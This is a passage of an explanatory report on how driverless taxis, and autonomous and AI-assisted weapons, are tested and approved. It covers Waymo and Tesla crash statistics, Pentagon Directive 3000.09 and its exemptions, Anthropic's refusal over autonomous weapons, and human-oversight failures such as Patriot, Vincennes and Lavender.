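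| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo was involved in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, while the benchmark predicted 93. The improvement was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with a predicted 169.

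Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because busy city streets have more crashes. This avoids the road-mix problem in Tesla's Autopilot figures. Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, so it may understate how often human drivers have serious-injury crashes.

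The traffic counts are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the comparison for the time of day. None of its current cities gets much snow. Outside analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore support the service as it operates now, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a blizzard.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating such drivers is too low a standard. Waymo's cars seem to meet a somewhat higher standard. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, they had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years.

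The best independent check is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They read crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all such crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample there was small. Waymo's cars were also 40% less likely to be rear-ended, which is evidence against the suspicion that they avoid hitting other cars by braking so abruptly that they get hit from behind.

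The same method can't assess Waymo's competitors. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing types of crashes, but that can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people. The IIHS researchers also warn that reading every report by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

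Crash rates can miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, a fault that was obvious without a statistical test.

### Too few miles to measure deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation but do not meet its standard, which allows no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the death still counts in a comparison that includes crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

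At the death rate RAND used, about three people would die over the distance Waymo has driven. With so few expected deaths, luck could make the fleet look safer or more dangerous than it is. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. The evidence is strong for its serious-injury category, which includes deaths. The published figures imply about three such crashes, while the benchmark predicts 58.

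Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's record so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next release. Even at the roughly 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, a single version would need well over a year to cover 275 million miles.

### What remote assistants can and cannot do

When a Waymo car's software encounters something unusual, such as a confusing road closure, it can contact a remote human assistant, who looks at the scene and supplies information. The car still does the driving. California treats this job differently from remote driving, in which a person operates the vehicle from elsewhere. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while assistants need only a valid driving licence.

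A remote assistant who waits for requests can help only with problems that the software recognises. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, it won't request help. Even if it did, there would rarely be time for the assistant to respond, because the assistant starts with no knowledge of the scene. Remote assistants therefore can't be credited with preventing the sudden, unnoticed errors that a safety driver is supposed to catch, so the safety of the driving depends on the machine.

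Remote staff can also become a bottleneck. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many requests came in at once that replies were delayed and cars sat stopped in the road. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission later had Waymo explain its procedures for such disruptions before approving its next expansion.

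California also requires a backup communications network, constant monitoring of the link and a description of what the car will do if the link fails. These rules make sense if the person's main job is to get a stopped car moving again.

### Tesla's disappearing monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. Texas did not then require a state permit for driverless cars, so the monitor was Tesla's own precaution. When the company started a similar service in the San Francisco Bay Area a few weeks later, it put a driver behind the wheel because it had not applied for the permits California required to operate without one.

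Tesla used similar technology in California and Austin, so the difference in the human's role is one of the clearest signs of an approval rule changing that role. It does not show that Tesla could have met California's requirements. Tesla's use of monitors in Austin suggests that it had doubts about unsupervised driving even where the law allowed it.

By August 2026 Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously, without those monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed a million miles without a monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that the company sent out dozens of Cybercabs the same day. These have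 no steering wheel or brake pedal, so a passenger could not take over.

By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin would have about three injury crashes in a million miles. Tesla has therefore driven enough miles to show whether its cars crash several times as often as human drivers, provided someone publishes the crashes alongside the miles. It has driven far too few to compare death rates.

### New approval routes

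On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation 185, is for countries that use type approval. The other is a global technical regulation that countries with self-certification, such as the United States, can write into their own law.

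Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent formal notice of it on 30 July, and the underlying treaty gives countries six months to object, so the regulation could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the UN technical regulation on automated driving as built around a safety case instead of a single performance measure. Makers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, run a safety management system and keep monitoring their cars after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

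Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes the drunk and distracted people in Waymo's benchmark. How strict this is will depend on how officials measure a careful driver, because there are no crash statistics for careful drivers alone. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. A service with nobody in that seat needs a licensed operator. The government planned to permit pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

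In the United States, the main federal obstacle is that some safety standards assume a car has controls and mirrors for a human driver. Waymo could meet these standards because it kept the steering wheel in its first fleets. A company that can't comply may ask NHTSA for an exemption, which ordinarily covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In August 2025 NHTSA also granted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, an exemption to demonstrate its American-built vehicles, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA has begun rewriting some of the standards, and in early 2026 House members proposed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would raise the limit to 90,000 vehicles and require makers to prepare a safety case. An exemption from the rule on mirrors doesn't show that the software can drive, so raising the limit without requiring a safety case would allow more exempt vehicles without closing the certification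 gap.

### Did deployment rise where a route opened?

Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and that total more than doubled in the next nine months. In California, the company added parts of Los Angeles and then San José after the state approved them. For its latest expansion there, it waited almost nine months between the DMV's approval in November 2025 and the CPUC's in August 2026.

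Permissive rules seem to help companies whose technology is ready but do little for others, so permission was probably not the main obstacle to driverless taxis. About 55% of Waymo's miles are in California, which has some of the strictest rules in the country. Texas had a permissive law for years before any company offered a large service there. Arizona, which has looser rules than California, did get public driverless rides years earlier, and Phoenix is still Waymo's largest single area, with 92 million miles.

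Money also helps explain why Waymo persisted while carmakers withdrew their Level 3 systems. A taxi company that removes the driver saves wages on every trip, which can pay for years of testing and paperwork, while a private motorist gains much less from being able to answer emails in slow traffic.

States differed more sharply on driverless trucks. California barred those over 10,000 pounds until April 2026, while Trucking Dive lists Texas, Arizona and Michigan among the states that already allowed driverless freight. Companies therefore developed the business in Texas. This shows that a ban works, but California's was based on weight, regardless of what evidence the trucks' makers could offer.

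Even in Texas, companies allowed to operate without a driver sometimes still put a person in the driver's seat. In May 2025 the trucking company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora said the observer was unnecessary for safety, and no regulator had required one.

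## What does the Pentagon's autonomous weapons review require, and which weapons avoid it?

Pentagon policy does not require an operator to approve each attack by a weapon, just as Texas law did not require the observer in Aurora's truck. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, explains that the omission was intentional. Yet as of July 2026, according to Just Security, there were no reports of the American military deploying an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets.

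According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive's requirement for human judgment means that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Horowitz gives the example of a missile that an operator launches on a commander's authority and that then uses computer vision to find its own target. Nobody could call it back, but Horowitz thinks the commander and the operator would already have exercised the required judgment. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because a 2022 policy keeps a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions about using them.

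### How intent decides a weapon's category

The directive defines autonomous weapons by their ability to select and attack targets without further human help, but semi-autonomous weapons by how the military intends to use them. A drone that can choose its own targets therefore seems to fit both definitions if the military intends it to attack only targets an operator has chosen.

In practice, whether a weapon needs senior review depends on its intended use. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons unless they have a mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". In the directive's flow chart, the outcome likewise depends on whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" semi-autonomously. Tesla relied on a similar rule in its letters to California, under which the driver's intended role determined whether the company needed a permit.

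Once an exempt weapon is in service, Pentagon policy bars commanders from using or modifying it in a way that falls outside its exemption without the senior officials' approval. A software update that makes an existing weapon autonomous needs the full review, unless another exemption applies.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is still vague when an operator selects a group of targets. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't specify whether the drones may then search for the tanks individually. If they may, a swarm that searches the countryside for tanks could count as semi-autonomous.

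The directive excludes some systems, including cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. Software that recommends targets to a commander may therefore be exempt. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

### What the tests must show

The directive requires testing, with or without a senior review, that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete each attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator what to do. The 2012 version called for testing to "ensure" all this, which no test can do.

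The directive doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but sets no thresholds itself. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", because a weapon has to be useful as well as safe. Officials could therefore approve a weapon on modest evidence or demand more than any developer could supply.

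Even a modest target would take a lot of testing. To have 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong thing in fewer than one engagement in a thousand, the military would need 3,000 engagements without a mistake, by the 3/p rule. Most would have to be simulated, and all would have to resemble combat against an enemy trying to fool the weapon.

The same under secretary must ensure that engineers write "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For AI, the directive calls for testable requirements that put the Pentagon's ethical principles into practice, and for guidance on how to test. The directive gives no reason for this difference, but one possible reason is that "enemy tank" is as hard to specify completely as "pedestrian".

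Frequent updates make the work harder, because any change to a weapon after its initial operational tests needs appropriate retesting to check that it hasn't weakened a critical safety feature. Developers of weapons that use AI must also show that they can quickly reprogram the software with new data, which they may need to do often if, for example, the enemy keeps changing its camouflage.

Adding an operator doesn't exempt a weapon from any of these requirements, although testers have less to prove about a machine that never selects a target. The larger effect is that the weapon no longer needs senior review.

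### The two senior reviews

Officials judge a weapon's design and test plans at the first senior review, and the evidence from testing and training at the second.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
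| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The weapon, training and doctrine have demonstrably allowed for it |
| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests | The tests assess performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

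Other checks cover risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether operators can understand the controls. The officials must verify seven points at each stage, or 14 in all, up from 11 in the 2012 version.

Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that the directive does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments, so developers can do all of these before the first review. According to the article, even the most advanced programmes were still at that stage in 2023, including the Air Force's drones for flying alongside fighter jets and the Navy's uncrewed ships.

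The 2012 directive did not make clear whether retraining a machine-learning model would require another review. In a 2022 CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, former Pentagon AI official Gregory Allen warned that reviewing every update could make a formidable barrier insurmountable. He suggested that officials approve the process for retraining and testing a model, and list the changes that would require a new review. The 2023 version instead requires a new review when the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. It doesn't define "substantially", so a developer may have to ask whether an update needs a new review.

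### Which weapons are exempt

The directive exempts four categories of weapons from the review. One is semi-autonomous weapons, and another is autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming. The other two are operator-supervised defensive weapons that select only equipment as targets.

| Weapon and use | Operator's role | Senior review needed? |
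|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | Selects the target | No |
| Automatic gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | Supervises | No |
| Automatic gun that protects an uncrewed ship from drones | Supervises | No, since 2023 |
| Jammer that picks out enemy radars by itself | None required | No |
| Automatic gun that defends a base by shooting at people | Supervises | Yes |
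| Drone that searches for any tank of a certain model | Supervises or has no part | Yes |

The exemption for the automatic guns in the second and third rows depends on an operator being able to stop them. Without that operator, the same gun would need senior review. This is the rule-based version of the step in which adding a human makes a machine easier to approve. The design must let operators end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but the exemption doesn't depend on a measured catch rate.

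The Navy has used one such gun, the Phalanx, since 1980. A person normally controls it but can switch it to automatic when too many missiles or aircraft are approaching for a human to track. Horowitz argues that such weapons don't need senior review because existing checks ensure that they are safe. These weapons also show that the military will let a machine choose targets when the task is narrow enough. An object flying fast toward a warship is much easier to specify than a hostile vehicle in a town. But Breaking Defense notes that Patriot air-defence launchers fired in error in 2003.

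The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and it may be broader than it looks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an automatic cannon for self-defence and fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them, even though the exemption excludes human targets and tanks usually have people inside.

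The 2023 version also exempts defensive weapons that are far from the base they protect but networked to it. Breaking Defense concludes that such a weapon could still fire after the network failed and its remote supervisor lost sight of it. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement that operators can intervene, and the exemption doesn't address what should happen when the link fails. The 2012 version explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to make sure that a weapon that lost contact would not start selecting targets by itself. The 2023 version drops that wording, although a weapon intended to behave that way would no longer meet the definition of semi-autonomous.

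The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 version of the directive excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version drops that exclusion but separately requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. A waiver shouldn't remove that requirement or the testing requirements, because they are in other parts of the directive.

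### A review with no public cases

For ten years, nobody seems to have used the process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes a Pentagon spokesperson saying in March 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". In 2022, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

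The Pentagon then stopped saying whether weapons had gone through review. Campaigners asked whether any had done so under the old version, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). On 30 January 2023, five days after the new version took effect, an official told them that the Pentagon couldn't comment on individual weapons. A senior Pentagon expert on autonomy later told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", and suggested that the details were classified. That September, spokespeople again refused to comment on individual weapons.

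The expert may have meant that a weapon was under review, or only that the new working group had begun advising developers. Officials may have switched from "none" to "no comment" because "none" was no longer true, or because they had adopted a general policy of not discussing weapons. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them.

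### Why did nobody apply for ten years?

The review may have discouraged people from proposing autonomous weapons. Allen argues that the best evidence of its rigour is that no Pentagon organisation "has even tried" to pass it. Developers had to provide considerable evidence that they met each of 11 requirements, and get signatures from the military's highest-ranking officer and two under secretaries. If Allen is right, this burden of proof kept operators in charge of weapons, much as the certification claim predicts.

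But a process can go unused without being difficult. Horowitz, who helped rewrite the directive and so has reason to present it as workable, describes the review as a "simple checklist" of things developers should be able to show about any weapon, such as that soldiers can use it lawfully. Confusion about the process, rather than its rigour, may also have put developers off. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 version left people unsure whom to talk to or how to start a review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the 2023 version made it easier to proceed by showing developers which criteria they had to meet.

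Another possibility is that no American weapon needed the review, because existing defensive systems were exempt and newer autonomous ones were still experiments. This explanation fits the 2019 and 2022 statements best. Even so, it was feasible to build a weapon that needed review. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, can circle an area for up to nine hours, find a radar by its emissions and destroy it without human approval. Its maker calls it autonomous. The United States could presumably have developed something similar, so the lack of weapons to review was partly a choice.

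These two explanations are hard to separate. If a programme manager keeps an operator in the loop to avoid the review, the weapon no longer needs it, and a spokesperson can truthfully say that no weapon has needed it. The Pentagon may have better evidence. Under the directive, the department's acquisition rules must make programmes document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Those documents should show how many weapons are exempt because they have an operator. Earlier drafts of the designs could show whether the operator was included from the start or added after someone noticed the review requirement.

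The 2019 statement would also be true if the Pentagon had waived the review for every weapon that needed it, as Breaking Defense points out. But there is no public evidence that it granted any waivers, and Horowitz's 2022 comment that nobody had triggered the process makes waivers less likely.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an archived copy of the provision, shows that each notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. The notice must be unclassified, but the Pentagon can put details in a classified annex. An earlier act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act adds legal reviews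 to what those reports must cover. Neither requirement obliges the Pentagon to tell the public.

The public record best supports the view that no weapon formally needed review in the decade to 2022. It doesn't show how often this was because someone had kept an operator to avoid a review.

### Officers who thought a human was mandatory

Some officers thought the rules required a human in the loop. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who was responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Allen's commentary calls this simply wrong. The directive exempted some uses even from senior review, including shooting down attacking drones.

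Two months later General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said that a human had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against another human, and thought this was well within current policy. Murray began the remark with "Where I draw the line", so it was a moral position as well as a reading of the rules. Murray might have kept that position even after learning that the directive allowed more.

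This misunderstanding is a serious alternative to the certification explanation. An officer who thinks policy forbids an autonomous weapon won't ask for one, however good the test results are. A missing approval still holds the weapon back, but only because the officer wrongly thinks nobody can grant it. The mistake also weakens Allen's argument about deterrence. If people at Pelini's level thought requests would automatically be refused, we can infer little from the lack of applications about how hard the review is to pass.

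Confusion about the directive continued after it was rewritten. In 2025, Horowitz complained that myths about it were creating "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to autonomy. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a statement that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is incorrect, because a Phalanx in automatic mode can fire without an operator approving each target.

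### Altius and Switchblade

The unused abilities of the Altius and the Switchblade 600 look like similar evidence for the certification claim, but the directive treats them differently.

The Switchblade could keep chasing a target that its operator had already selected, but operators flew it most of the way themselves. The directive explicitly counts such tracking as semi-autonomous, so they could have handed over control much earlier without triggering a senior review. The review requirement therefore doesn't explain why they kept control. They may have wanted to keep the option of calling off the attack.

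The Altius, which can carry out a whole attack by itself and coordinate with other drones, is a better candidate. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". If it were used that way to attack enemy forces, it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the defensive exemptions wouldn't cover it. If an operator instead decides whether to strike each target, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The Altius therefore sits just below the threshold, where weapons should bunch if the certification claim is right.

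One drone isn't enough to establish a pattern, and the account of how operators use it comes from its maker, Anduril. There is also a good technical reason to keep the operator. Horowitz thinks autonomous weapons work best on a "clean" battlefield, where they might accurately identify enemy ships or aircraft. Recognising an individual soldier is harder, and judging whether a person is a combatant is harder still. Horowitz considers an autonomous tank among the most difficult weapons to build and test because it could encounter many kinds of situations and targets. A drone that attacks ground forces has some of the same problems. Without Anduril's test results, outsiders can't tell whether the drone has an operator because it is known to make mistakes or because its reliability hasn't been proven.

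Weapons that the directive doesn't cover offer a rough comparison. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia in February 2025 deployed the V2U, a drone that can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of Turkey's Kargu-2 drone in Libya without a data link to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, which intends a human to carry out the drone's strikes, disputes this. These examples suggest that some militaries allow more autonomy than the United States has acknowledged. But war also gives them a strong reason to allow it, because jamming the radio link can make a remotely piloted drone useless. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the American review.

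### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026, Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, was willing to adapt its usage policies for the department but refused to allow its Claude models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

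Amodei claimed that the models were unreliable, which differs from a certification gap as defined here, where a system seems reliable but nobody can prove it. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because "not reliable enough" may partly mean that nobody can put a limit on how often the model will fail. His argument also applies only to large general-purpose models, which a Harpy doesn't need to home in on radar signals.

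The dispute shows that a supplier can limit autonomy before any official reviews a weapon. The refusal would have ruled out one way of building a future weapon, even if the three senior officials were ready to approve it. It didn't remove a known weapon from service, because the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

### The order to rewrite the directive

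The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year afterward. The memorandum also called for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant temporary exceptions. The memorandum names no company, but it would make a refusal like Anthropic's harder to sustain.

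The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that people can control. It doesn't specify whether the senior review should become easier. A separate instruction gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. Good methods could narrow the certification gap by making convincing evidence easier to produce. Dropping the review would let weapons into service without closing the gap.

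Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, feared that the Pentagon would weaken its directive on autonomous weapons. In a letter on 12 June, he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that Gallego warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. An enemy might deceive a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, hoping that the host country would expel American forces.

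The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. The Pentagon may have finished an update without announcing it. By law it must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it doesn't have to make that notice public. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

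## Is human judgment over automated and AI-assisted weapons substantive?

Directive 3000.09 will require any weapons the new command uses to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service reads that phrase as letting a commander exercise the judgment hours before the weapon picks a target. Under this reading, the commander does so by determining that the weapon's use will be careful, lawful and within the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when its forces may fire).

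The appropriate level of human judgment depends on the situation. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary published at West Point, suggests that a system defending against incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than an attack drone in a city. It also describes the policy as requiring that people can understand, intervene in and override what the weapon does. That is stricter than the Congressional Research Service's reading and seems to rule out Horowitz's example of a missile that nobody could call back. The directive fits the looser reading better, because it lets a weapon finish an attack alone within the time and area its commander intended. If specialists disagree about whether "appropriate" human judgment requires an override, developers can't learn much from the phrase about what to build.

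The main alternative is "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2025) has long called for it, and Major Jason DiNapoli, a serving officer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon's use of AI should meet that standard. The term has no agreed definition either, but its supporters generally want people to control individual attacks, not just the release of a weapon. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, more than 70 countries backed a binding standard of this kind, according to the Lieber Institute. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argued that existing law already requires judgment where it matters, and that a fixed standard would hamper American forces against enemies who ignored it.

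Judgment at the moment of deployment can be substantive. A commander planning an attack may have hours to think, a lawyer to consult and full authority to cancel, which is more than an operator at a screen usually has. But the commander can't catch a mistake the weapon makes after launch, so a safety assessment should not count the commander's judgment as a safeguard against such mistakes. The commander also needs to know how often the weapon picks the wrong target. If testers couldn't establish that, the commander doesn't know it either, and requiring the commander's approval does not close the certification gap.

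### Patriot crews who trusted the machine

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can classify and engage targets automatically while a crew supervises. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing Kevin Main and David Williams, who were aboard the jet. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, an American pilot, after the system misclassified his Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

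The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's communications were incomplete, so the crew lacked wider information about nearby aircraft, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world rather than the threat in Iraq. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

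The crew therefore had the authority to hold fire, but they had very little time, poor information, and training that gave them little reason to suspect a mistake. Their approval of the attack added almost nothing to the machine's classification.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of Patriot operations overall. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries operating, there were millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to kill someone.

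The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control, and said this would require changes to the software, displays and training. It didn't think telling crews to be more careful would be enough. It also noted that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. This part of the problem was a known weakness rather than a certification gap, because the military had seen the fault and fielded the system anyway, with a crew who couldn't make up for it.

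### When the crew misread good data

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The plane was an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and the ship's Aegis combat system had tracked it correctly. Shortly before the captain, Will Rogers, gave permission to fire, the recorded data showed the airliner at about 12,000 feet and climbing, but the crew reported it at about 7,800 feet and descending toward the ship.

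The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The inquiry suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. After someone suggested that the aircraft was an F-14, the crew seem to have interpreted later readings to fit. An operator also reported a military identification code, probably because the equipment was still set to read signals from around Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used.

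Rogers had full authority and what should have been excellent information. But his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and he decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. The displays also made mistakes easier. Altitude appeared as a number on a small screen, away from the large displays Rogers was watching, and an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

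Better automation might have saved Flight 655 by showing plainly that the aircraft was climbing, which would have contradicted what the crew were telling Rogers. Training operators only to trust the system or only to question it is inadequate, because the Patriot crew needed a reason to doubt their machine and the Vincennes crew needed to believe theirs. Operators need to know which of the system's outputs are reliable and have time to check the rest.

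### Lavender and the 20-second check

Patriot and Aegis dealt with fast-moving objects that might have been attacking. Militaries now also use software to suggest targets, and people may have much longer to review a suggestion if their commanders allow it.

Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, describes such a system. Six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous, told Abraham that early in the Gaza war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. After manually checking a sample of several hundred and finding the software right about 90% of the time, the army approved wide use of the lists and stopped requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was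 a man.

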